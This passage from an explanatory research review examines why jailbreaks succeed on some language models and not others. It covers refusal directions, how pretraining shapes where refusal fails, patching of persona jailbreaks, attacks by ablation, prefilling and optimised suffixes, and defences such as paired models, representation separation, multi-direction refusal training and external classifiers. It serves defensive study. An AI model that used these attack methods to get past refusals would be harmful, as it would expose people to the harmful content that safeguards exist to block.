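Adding the English refusal direction lowered the rate of non-refusal from 88 to 41 per cent in Bashkir and from 92 to 43 per cent in Tajik. The model could therefore refuse many of these requests once the direction was active, but the requests alone usually didn't activate it. This suggests that safety training generalised poorly at an earlier stage, perhaps in recognising harm. Wang and colleagues similarly found that activations separated harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. But in Llama the separation was clearer for Yoruba than for German, even though the model refused far less in Yoruba, so poor separation can't be the whole explanation.

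The language results are only indirect evidence about safety data, because neither study measured how many safety examples each model had in each language. A model may also misunderstand a Bashkir request and give an irrelevant answer, which these figures count as a failure to refuse. Machine translation adds to this uncertainty.

### Have developers patched the shared failures?

If developers train their models to resist widely known jailbreaks, the remaining failures could be mostly those particular to each model. Suppose 40 jailbreaks work on both of two models, and each model has 10 more that work only on it. Then 80 per cent of the jailbreaks that work on one model also work on the other. If both developers block the same 30 shared jailbreaks, that figure drops to 50 per cent, even though neither model has gained a new weakness.

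Wei and colleagues report that model developers had acknowledged jailbreaks and updated their models against them. They also point to signs that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. They tested four persona templates from a public jailbreak-sharing site, and three worked on GPT-4 for 50 to 75 per cent of requests. On Claude, two of those three never worked and the other worked for 9 per cent. The fourth template failed on both models.

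Claude also refused a harmless request inside these templates. This is the best sign of targeted training, because it suggests that the model had learned to refuse the templates themselves, whatever the request. But for every harmful request in the main test set, at least one of the other attacks worked on Claude.

The four persona templates account for a noticeable part of the difference between the two models. Across the 28 attacks that Wei and colleagues tried on both, the published success rates correlate at 0.58. Without those four templates, the correlation rises to 0.75. We would expect this if Anthropic had patched persona attacks more thoroughly than OpenAI had.

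But the pattern has other possible explanations. The team chose the templates partly by users' votes, and much of the public effort at the time went into jailbreaking ChatGPT, so popular templates may have suited OpenAI's models from the start. Two attacks that framed the request as reference writing also worked on GPT-4 for 38 and 50 per cent of requests, but never on Claude. Claude's resistance therefore extended beyond role play and may have come from broader differences in training. The claim that patching caused the difference is still an inference, and using it to explain why current assistants fail on different prompts is a larger one.

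The retraining study shows that patching isn't necessary for such differences, since nobody had adjusted any of its models in response to their failures.

The change of safety data also partly tests whether training against known jailbreaks leaves mainly the failures particular to each run, because the Tülu data include jailbreaks collected from real users. If it does, models from different runs should agree less after such training. On WildJailbreak prompts, they agreed more, with a correlation of 0.854 under the Tülu data compared with 0.778 under the replacement. On the human-written templates, the two correlations were almost identical. Training different runs on the same examples of a class of jailbreak may therefore make their failures on that class more alike, but developers who patch different classes could still make their models' failures diverge.

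## Why would the pretraining run shape failures if refusal is taught later?

Developers use post-training to teach models to refuse. In the retraining study, all the models were trained on the same safety examples, yet their failures matched closely only if they shared a base model. So pretraining has a large effect on where refusal fails, even though it doesn't teach refusal.

Chang and colleagues point out that earlier studies have not settled whether the structure behind refusal exists before post-training. If each base model can already refuse in its own way and post-training only strengthens that ability, that would easily explain why the pretraining run shapes failures.

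### Do base models refuse?

Most base models seldom refuse. Labunets gave 60 harmful requests to five released versions of OLMo 2 1B, from the base model to the finished assistant. The base model refused few of them, while the other four refused nearly all.

Some base models refuse more often than others, even before post-training. Nguyen and colleagues tested their three base models on 250 harmless prompts that look harmful before post-training them. Qwen3 8B refused 17.2 per cent, Llama 3.1 8B refused 6.0 per cent and Gemma 2 9B refused 0.4 per cent. Qwen's pretraining text may have included conversations with assistants, but the team didn't investigate this.

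A base model that doesn't refuse could still contain part of the refusal mechanism. Researchers have looked for it by comparing the model's internal directions before and after post-training, which starts from the base model's coordinates.

### How much does the direction change?

Reblitz-Richardson computed a refusal-like direction in the OLMo 3 7B base model and compared it with the refusal direction in the finished assistant. The table shows the result alongside some reference values.

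| Comparison | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Two unrelated directions, typical value | 0.012 |
| Unrelated directions that match how activations vary, 95th percentile | 0.070 |
| Refusal-like direction in the base model and final refusal direction | 0.155 |
| Moral directions before and after post-training | 0.757 |

The cosine of 0.155 is low but not just noise, because directions computed from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly. The base model therefore seems to have a weak precursor of the refusal direction.

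The precursor didn't move towards the final refusal direction during the last stage of pretraining. Across 13 checkpoints, its cosine with that direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155, while its cosine with its own end state rose from 0.93 to 1.

The moral directions survived post-training much better than the refusal-like one. Supervised fine-tuning turned them by about 40 degrees, which lowered their cosine to 0.757, compared with 0.155 for the refusal-like direction. Reblitz-Richardson contrasts the 0.155 with a cosine of 0.999, but 0.757 is the fairer comparison because the 0.999 measures how closely the moral directions had settled by the end of pretraining.

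Other model families show a similar contrast. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base and post-trained versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models. The direction that separates true statements from false ones was highly similar before and after post-training, but the refusal direction was not. Nguyen and colleagues also found that post-training moved the refusal direction away from the base model's.

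Labunets tested whether the refusal direction controls refusal at each stage of training. Ablating it had a negligible effect in the base model, a clear effect after supervised fine-tuning, and a larger effect in the later versions, although their directions closely resembled the fine-tuned model's. This suggests that a working refusal direction appears during supervised fine-tuning.

The base model's result is weak evidence, though, because ablation can't remove refusals that a model doesn't produce. Adding the direction would better test whether a base model could use it. Labunets also cautions that the base model could have another refusal mechanism that this method misses.

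### What might already be there

Arditi and colleagues reached a different conclusion after comparing four pairs of base and chat models. They measured how closely each base model's activations aligned with its chat model's refusal direction. As in the chat model, alignment was high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. They infer that the direction already exists in the base model and that safety training repurposes it.

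This can be consistent with the low cosines. Suppose the chat model's refusal direction is (0, 1), and the base model's averages for harmful and harmless requests differ by (13, 2). The cosine between this difference and the refusal direction is only 0.15. But the averages are still 2 apart along the refusal direction, which separates the two groups almost perfectly if individual requests typically vary by 0.5 around their group's average in that direction. So the base model can separate harmful from harmless requests along the later refusal direction even when most of the difference between them lies in another direction.

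The base model's direction may also represent something other than refusal, because a model that never refuses can still distinguish requests by harmfulness or wording. Zhao and colleagues found that the directions for harmfulness and refusal can be nearly perpendicular even within one chat model, so a low cosine between a base model's direction and the later refusal direction isn't surprising.

Du and colleagues found that the post-trained model's refusal direction worked in the base model, but the base model's direction had little effect in the post-trained one. They also cite a 2024 study by Kissane and colleagues that transferred refusal directions to base models. A base model's later layers can therefore respond to a refusal signal that the model doesn't normally produce strongly enough to cause a refusal.

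Together, these results suggest that pretraining supplies some parts of the refusal mechanism and post-training combines them into a working whole. None of the studies compares several pretraining runs on the same data, so they don't show whether those parts differ between runs.

### Changing the last 500 million tokens

A separate experiment shows that pretraining can affect refusal in ways that aren't visible until late in post-training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) started from an OLMo 2 1B checkpoint that had trained on 49 billion tokens. They made six copies and trained each one on 500 million more tokens of a different kind of text, such as ordinary web pages, mathematics or safety text. The safety text described harmful scenarios and included unsafe draft answers with critiques of those answers.

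All six copies then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusal. Afterwards, the web copy refused 89.5 per cent of plain harmful requests and the safety copy 88.2 per cent. The two also scored within about a point of each other on instruction following and general ability.

Both copies then went through the same preference training, which rewarded helpful answers and didn't target safety. The web copy's refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points and the safety copy's by 24.0. The gap was largest on one set of unsafe prompts, where the rates fell by 51.9 and 35.7 points.

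The safety copy also lost less refusal in three other tests. In two, the team replaced preference training with reinforcement learning on arithmetic, which the copies learned equally well. In the third, they repeated the original comparison with Pythia, a different model family.

| Later training | Refusal lost, web copy | Refusal lost, safety copy |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, preference training | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |
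| OLMo 2, greatest common divisors | 16.9 points | 6.1 points |
| OLMo 2, combining numbers to reach a target | 18.2 points | 10.5 points |
| Pythia, preference training | 25.3 points | 10.5 points |

The Pythia copies were less evenly matched. After fine-tuning, the safety copy refused 79.6 per cent of requests and the web copy refused 84.3 per cent. But the safety copy ended with the higher rate, 69.1 per cent compared with 59.0 per cent.

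The order of the training text also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on both safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders. Averaged over the three sets of requests, refusal fell by about 21 points in the copy trained on safety text last and by about 36 points in the copy trained on it first. The amount of safety text can't explain the difference, because both copies were trained on the same text.

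Synthetic educational text also gave partial protection, so the effect isn't entirely specific to safety text. After preference training, the copy trained on it had an overall refusal rate that was not significantly different from the safety copy's. Filtered web pages, mathematics, and text about values and model behaviour gave no protection, although the text about values and model behaviour contained more explicit refusals than the safety text.

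The copies may not have been perfectly matched after fine-tuning either. Lu and colleagues found no significant difference between the safety copy and any other, but with three training seeds per copy, their tests had little power to detect one. Their test across all six copies gave an F value of 3.3, just above the usual significance threshold of about 3.1. Such a mismatch doesn't explain the main result, though, because the safety copy started slightly below the web copy.

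### When the effect fades

The safety text's advantage over web text shrank when the team added the same 500 million tokens later in pretraining:

| Tokens before the final text | Final text as a share | Reduction in refusal lost |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | about 0.5 points |

The middle result had a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds, so it's compatible with no effect. The last may partly reflect a ceiling, because after preference training the web copy from the latest checkpoint still refused 99.7 per cent of requests in one set and 84.7 per cent in another, so there was little loss of refusal for safety text to prevent.

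To avoid this problem, the team also shortened the final text while keeping the early checkpoint. Five million tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the earlier training, had almost no effect, but 50 million tokens, about 0.1 per cent, had a clear one. So the effect depends on how much text comes last. But the text's share of training may not be all that matters, since a similar share gave an uncertain result at the 504-billion-token checkpoint.

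These experiments measured how often models refused plain requests, not which jailbreaks worked on them. The copies were also trained on different data, whereas separate runs in the retraining study used the same data. The experiments therefore don't directly explain the retraining results, but they show that two models can seem equally ready for further training and still respond to it differently because of their pretraining.

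### New refusals from inherited features

The following explanation is an inference from these studies, none of which tested it directly. Each pretraining run learns its own features, which are the properties of text that the model's activations represent. Post-training then builds a new refusal response from those features. If two models represent a disguised request differently, the same safety examples will teach them to refuse different disguises.

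A simplified model shows how this could happen. Suppose pretraining fixes the features φ(x) for each prompt x, and post-training adjusts only a set of weights w that turn them into a refusal score:

score(x) = w · φ(x)

One training step on a harmful request x₀ adds ηφ(x₀) to the weights, where η is the size of the step. The score of any other prompt then changes by

change in score(x) = η φ(x) · φ(x₀)

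Training therefore increases refusal most on prompts whose features resemble those of the training example. In this invented example, the weights start at zero, η is 1, and both models train once on the plain request. A model refuses when its score is above 0.5.

| Prompt | Features in run A | Score in run A | Features in run B | Score in run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | (1, 0) | 1, refuses | (1, 0) | 1, refuses |
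| Story | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8, refuses | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28, complies |
| Odd spelling | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28, complies | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8, refuses |

Both runs learn from the same example and end with the same weights, (1, 0), but they fail on different disguises because they arrange the prompts differently, not because their coordinates differ.

Real post-training changes the features as well as the weights. Labunets approximates the change in an activation after one training step of the whole network as −ηJJᵀg, where η is the learning rate, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, and J describes how the activation responds to each of the network's parameters. Since J depends on the network's current state, the same example can change two base models differently.

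This explanation fits evidence from the moral and truthfulness directions that post-training can preserve much of what a model learned earlier. Du and colleagues also found that Llama 3.1 8B stored facts in nearly the same locations before and after post-training, with correlations of at least 0.98. Activations that carried facts in the base model almost always worked when the team copied them into the post-trained model, but copying in the other direction often failed. Post-training had therefore kept the old representations and added new ones.

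The explanation also fits the retraining study. Two models built on the same base model inherit the same features, so identical safety examples should generalise similarly in both. Separate pretraining runs can produce different features, even with the same seed. In the projection transplant, giving one model another's refusal signal for each prompt closed about half the gap between their failures. We would expect this if the same prompt activates refusal to different degrees in different runs.

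Angell and colleagues' distillation experiment adds some support. Training a model on another model's harmless answers changed which attacks transferred, though perhaps not by changing the trained model's features.

Nguyen and colleagues offer more direct but weaker evidence that models inherit a concept of harm. In eight of their nine post-trained models, copying activations at the first layer already affected refusal, which they take as a sign that the concept comes from pretraining. But activations that early still closely reflect the words of the request, so copying them may do little more than change the request.

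### Other explanations

The base models might have similar features but learn differently during post-training. For example, one could adjust its existing features easily, while another might need to form new ones. Lu and colleagues' results fit this explanation as well as they fit inherited features. Preference training changed the parameters of their web and safety copies by almost exactly the same amount, which rules out the idea that the safety copy kept its refusals because it barely changed. But equal amounts of change can have different effects. Projections onto the refusal direction didn't clearly separate the two copies, and the team did not identify a mechanism.

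Pretraining runs could also produce models that differ in how readily they comply, rather than in how they represent harm. One base model might be better at continuing a story and another at reading odd spelling. If post-training pushed both equally towards refusal, each could still comply with harmful requests in the disguise it handles best. This difference can't easily explain the whole pattern, because the transplant changed only the refusal signal and still closed half the gap, but it could explain some of the rest.

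It's also possible that each run forms its own weak refusal mechanism during pretraining. The low cosine similarity in OLMo 3 makes it unlikely that post-training simply strengthens that mechanism, but this measurement comes from only one pretraining run. The behaviour of Qwen3's base model also shows that models differ in how much they refuse before post-training.

Models that differed only in their post-training order failed on nearly the same prompts, which makes random variation in post-training a much less likely explanation.

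### How to test the explanation

Researchers could separate inherited features from differences in how refusal is learned by keeping the base models fixed. They would take base models from several pretraining runs with the same data recipe and record each model's activations on the same safety examples. For each model, they would train a linear classifier on those activations to predict which requests the model should refuse. With a standard penalty on large weights, the classifier has a single best solution, so the path of training can't affect the result. They would then score the jailbreak prompts with each classifier.

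If the inherited-features account is right, differences between two runs' scores should predict which jailbreaks break one post-trained model but not the other. If the scores agree while the failures differ, differences in learning would be the more likely explanation. The test should also measure how readily each base model begins to answer each jailbreak, to check whether differences in compliance predict the failures better.

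This wouldn't require new pretraining, because the DataDecide base models are public and Chang and colleagues have released their post-trained models with labels for each prompt. But a negative result would be hard to interpret, because a linear classifier could miss features that full post-training uses.

Researchers could also test the cause directly by training base model A on harmless text from base model B to make their features more alike, then giving both the same safety training. As a control, they could do the same with a second copy of A, using text from a model produced by a third pretraining run. If inherited features matter, the first copy's failures should move closer to B's than the control's do.

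## What does this mean for testing and protecting a model?

Most safety tests use one finished model. They can show how that model fails, but people often use the results to draw conclusions about an attack, a training dataset or the model's next version. The retraining study shows how often some of these conclusions would be wrong.

### Which attack works best

For each model, Chang and colleagues ranked their 91 attack templates by how often they succeeded. The top template was the same for 67 per cent of pairs of models from the same pretraining run, but for only 27 per cent of pairs from separate runs on the same data.

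Several templates may be nearly tied for first place, so larger leads are more informative. When one template succeeds 10 to 20 percentage points more often than another on the tested model, the order reverses 2.2 per cent of the time on another model from the same run, but 25.3 per cent of the time on a model from a separate run on the same data. Leads of more than 20 points reverse 0.05 per cent of the time within a run and 8.9 per cent of the time between runs.

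The full rankings agree better than this suggests, with a corrected rank correlation of 0.74 between runs. Each template's score also comes from only 5 to 24 prompts. Runs differ most in how well particular templates work with particular requests, so testing each template with more requests might give steadier rankings. A tester can expect a strong template to stay fairly strong on another run, but results from one model are poor evidence about which of two good templates is better.

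Testing several runs helps find attacks that work broadly. About 16 per cent of the prompts broke both models of a same-run pair at least nine times in ten. 6.8 per cent broke all six models of a data recipe that often, and 0.5 per cent, or about 16 prompts, did so for one model from each of the 75 runs. The shares fall partly because a prompt has to break more models to count, but those 16 or so prompts are the best candidates for revealing a weakness that all such models share.

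### How many models a comparison needs

Average failure rates also vary between runs, so testing one model from each of two data recipes ranks the recipes in the wrong order in 23.4 per cent of comparisons. The error rate is 45 per cent for recipes whose averages differ by less than one percentage point, and 0.6 per cent for those at least eight points apart.

The typical error in a recipe's estimated average depends on n, the number of base models, and k, the number of times the team post-trains each one.

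typical error = √(B² ÷ n + P² ÷ (n × k))

B is the spread between pretraining runs, 2.7 points, and P is the spread between post-training orders, 2.1 points. The published results, which use unrounded values and include sampling noise, are:

| Base models | Post-trained models from each | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.44 points |
| 1 | 4 | 2.93 points |
| 2 | 1 | 2.43 points |
| 3 | 1 | 1.99 points |

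Repeating post-training takes little compute compared with pretraining, but it reduces only the second term. With one base model, the error can't fall below 2.7 points however many times a team repeats post-training. By the same formula, a team would need 12 base models to bring the error down to one point.

This error affects claims about data or training methods. A company that only wants to know how often its own product fails can test that product directly and doesn't need to estimate an average over other training runs.

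For now, developers have to post-train a model and test the result to find out which prompts break it. Chang and colleagues tried to forecast the part of the failures particular to each run from measurements of its base model, but the forecasts scored only 0.014, and the interval included zero.

### Recognising a run by its failures

The prompts that break a model can also reveal which pretraining run it came from. The team took two post-trained models from each of the 75 base models, using one as a reference and the other as a test. They compared each test model's vulnerability profile with those of all 75 references and picked the reference with the highest correlation. That reference came from the same pretraining run as the test model every time.

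With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, the method still identified the right run 98 per cent of the time, compared with 1.3 per cent for guessing. Fifty prompts are enough because models from the same run are so much more alike than any others that even a rough estimate of the correlations usually ranks the right run first. Identifying the data recipe of an unfamiliar run was much harder. Even with all the prompts, the method was right for only 24 of 50 models.

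The 98 per cent applies to an easy version of the problem, in which the right run was always among the candidates and all the models had the same safety data. After the team changed the safety data, 50 prompts identified the right run only 14 per cent of the time, and 1,000 prompts 87 per cent. The full set still identified the right run for all 12 models, but for one of them the margin in correlation was only 0.001.

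An outsider using this method to check whether two commercial assistants share a base model would probably need many prompts. The check could still fail, because companies can change much more in post-training than the safety examples.

### Using a second model as a check

A developer could run two models on every request and give an answer only if neither refuses. How much this helps depends on how far their failures overlap. As an illustration, suppose each model fails on 10 per cent of prompts. With a correlation of c between their failures, the formula for joint failures gives

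both fail = 0.1 × 0.1 + c × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.01 + 0.09c

| Correlation between failures | Both models fail | Share of the first model's failures that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.8, the second model removes less than a fifth of failures, compared with nine tenths if the two models failed independently.

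The 0.8 is close to the correlation between separate runs in the retraining study, but the study's correlation compares failure rates, while the formula treats each prompt as either a success or a failure. Counting a prompt as a failure only if it breaks the model at least nine times in ten fits the formula better. By that count, the published figures imply that a typical model fails on about 21.6 per cent of prompts. Two models trained on the same data both fail on 13.2 per cent, compared with 4.7 per cent if their failures were independent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. Using a second model trained on different data hardly helps, since both models then fail on 12.7 per cent.

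Chang and colleagues also tested a rule under which a pair of models refuses a request if either model does. Pairing models from separate runs reduced the share of reliable jailbreaks 1.28 times as much as pairing models from the same run. The researchers had predicted a ratio of at least 1.5. Even a near-copy helps under this rule, because the models' answers are random and a jailbreak must get past both. If each model independently complies 90 per cent of the time, both comply 81 per cent of the time. However, any such pair will refuse more harmless requests than one model alone.

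These results come from a fixed set of prompts. An attacker who can query the pair can look for prompts that break both models, much as Schaeffer and colleagues found single images that broke eight models at once.

The same model can do the check if it sees different text. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes a system in which a model rereads its own answer in a fresh context and judges whether it is harmful. This context leaves out the conversation that produced the answer, including the attacker's wrapper. The results differed sharply between the two models tested, so this kind of check also needs testing on each model.

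An earlier design in the same work screened requests first and gave extra protection only to suspicious ones. The screen missed 116 cases, which led to 73 per cent of the successful attacks on that design. If one check decides whether the others run, its mistakes can undo the benefit of having several.

### Training representations apart

If attacks transfer between models because the models represent harmful requests in similar ways, training a model to represent them differently might stop the transfer. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) tried this on five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

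For each model, they chose a second model, called the anchor, and left it unchanged. They then trained a small add-on for the first model that lowered the kernel alignment between the two models' activations on harmful requests, so that the models arranged these requests less similarly. They also trained the add-on to push harmful requests towards the first model's own refusal direction and to preserve that model's responses to harmless requests. The training used 30 harmful requests and no jailbreaks.

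The team tested each defended model on 2,000 prompts with optimised suffixes, 100 from each of 20 source models. Transfer to Mistral 7B fell from 36 to 1.1 per cent, and none of the five defended models exceeded 1.1 per cent.

But separating the representations may not be what stopped the attacks. When the team removed the separation from Mistral's training and kept the rest, transfer still fell to zero. The separation mainly limited refusals of harmless requests, which rose by 4.1 percentage points with it and 32.4 without it. A weaker separation raised them by 76.4 points, so even this benefit depends on careful tuning.

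The idea behind the defence is also uncertain. Within a model family, more similar pairs tended to show more transfer (rank correlation 0.91). Between families, more similar pairs tended to show less (−0.34), yet the defended models in the main results all used anchors from other families.

The low success rates also depend on what counts as a success. Defended models often answered harmful requests with fluent text that contained nothing usable, such as descriptions of invented devices. Wertheizer and colleagues reviewed flagged answers by hand and did not count the unusable ones as successful attacks. Those answers would have counted as successes in the retraining study because they are not refusals.

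The defence targets shared failures, but it also gives some protection against model-specific ones. When the team ran five attacks directly against each defended model, the success rate fell in 21 of the 25 attack-model combinations and rose in none. An attack that optimises continuous vectors still succeeded 40 to 88 per cent of the time on the two largest models, and one that repeatedly rewords requests succeeded 42 per cent of the time on Llama 3, down from 50 per cent without the defence.

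### Training several refusal directions

In many models, ablating one direction is enough to disable refusal, even though other directions can also control it. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, trained models to keep refusing when one such direction fails. Their method repeats three steps for up to ten rounds:

1. Find a direction that controls refusal in the current model.
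2. Ablate it, along with all the directions from earlier rounds, while the model processes harmful requests.
3. Train the model to refuse those requests anyway, while keeping its responses to harmless requests close to the original model's.

In Llama 3 8B, ablating all ten directions after training raised the rate of harmful answers only from 0 to 1 per cent. In a comparison version, each round of training ablated only the newest direction. That version also learned several directions that could produce refusals, but they weren't independent, and ablating all of them raised the rate to 97 per cent.

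Only the first five of the ten directions were clearly active on harmful requests, though, so the ten aren't equally useful safeguards. A new search of the finished model also found a direction whose removal raised the rate of harmful answers to 17 per cent.

The average success rate of six attacks across five models fell from about 28 per cent to 1.6 per cent after the training. Three of the attacks searched for prompts that worked on the defended model itself, and the others used fixed templates or general ways of rewriting a request. The defence therefore addresses both shared and model-specific failures.

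An existing defence that trains models to resist disturbed activations averaged 2.1 per cent, which was not significantly different from the result for Coalson and Hong's method. Their method had a clearer advantage on harmless requests, of which its models answered 88.5 per cent, compared with 77.6 per cent for the existing defence.

Some failure rates were also well above the average. An attack that reorders the words of a request still worked 21.5 per cent of the time on Gemma 2 9B, down from 82 per cent. When an attacker could supply the beginning of the answer, Llama 3 8B complied 83.5 to 87.5 per cent of the time. Repeated attempts were more successful than single ones. With up to 7,200 random variations of each request, attacks succeeded on 14 per cent of requests to Llama 2 7B and 12 per cent of those to Gemma 2 2B.

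The experiments didn't include reasoning models or compare separate pretraining runs. Two runs of the same procedure could learn different sets of directions, so the remaining failures might still be particular to each run.

### Classifiers outside the model

A developer can also protect a model with separate classifiers. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers monitor a model's inputs and outputs and block harmful content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that needs much less compute and refuses fewer requests than the previous one.

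*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a system in which classifiers that use little compute screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that use more. Some of its classifiers judge an answer together with the conversation that led to it, because earlier classifiers that were given only the output were vulnerable. This seems to conflict with having a model re-read its answer without the conversation. Leaving out the conversation keeps the attacker's wording away from the check, but it can also hide what the answer means, for instance if the user and the model have agreed on substitute words. A system could use both kinds of check.

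An outside classifier can stop both shared and model-specific failures, because it can block a harmful answer regardless of which pretraining run produced the model. However, any kind of harmful content the classifier fails to detect becomes a weakness shared by every model it protects.

The system also uses linear probes. If these take the model's activations as input, as probes usually do, developers would need to refit them after each new pretraining run, because separate runs have different internal coordinates.

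Classifiers also cover only some kinds of harm. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic published a list of the cybersecurity harms its classifiers are and are not meant to prevent. Where no classifier applies, protection depends on the model's own refusals.

Layers of protection can make it harder to agree on what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic said this was not a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since published an early draft of a framework for rating jailbreak severity, which could make such claims easier to compare.

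### Testing a new version

Chang and colleagues suggest that a new pretraining run may need its own red-teaming, meaning organised attempts to break the model, even if the data are the same. An assistant that keeps its old base model but gets new post-training still needs new tests, because new safety data changed failures in the retraining study more than a new run did.

Retesting only the jailbreaks that worked on the old version can make the new one look safer than it is. In the retraining study, 61 per cent of the prompts that broke one model at least nine times in ten did the same to another model trained on the same data. A developer who retested only such prompts would conclude that the number of reliable jailbreaks had fallen by 39 per cent, even if the new model had just as many.

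The strict threshold exaggerates this effect, but the test would still favour the new version with a looser threshold, because the list leaves out prompts that break only that version. Developers can avoid this bias by testing both versions on the same full set of prompts, including those that failed to break the old one. Finding new attacks suited to the new version also requires another search.

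Anthropic publishes new test results for at least some minor updates. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it released a system card, a report on the models' capabilities and safety, with new cybersecurity evaluations and a description of the safeguards. This is only one company's practice, and average results in such a report wouldn't show whether the same prompts break the model both before and after an update.

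The intended behaviour can also change between versions. Anthropic designed Fable 5.1's safeguards to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, except that they allow some work on finding software vulnerabilities. An answer that counts as a failure for Fable 5 may therefore be acceptable from Fable 5.1, so anyone comparing their failures has to leave out such prompts or judge each version by its own rules.
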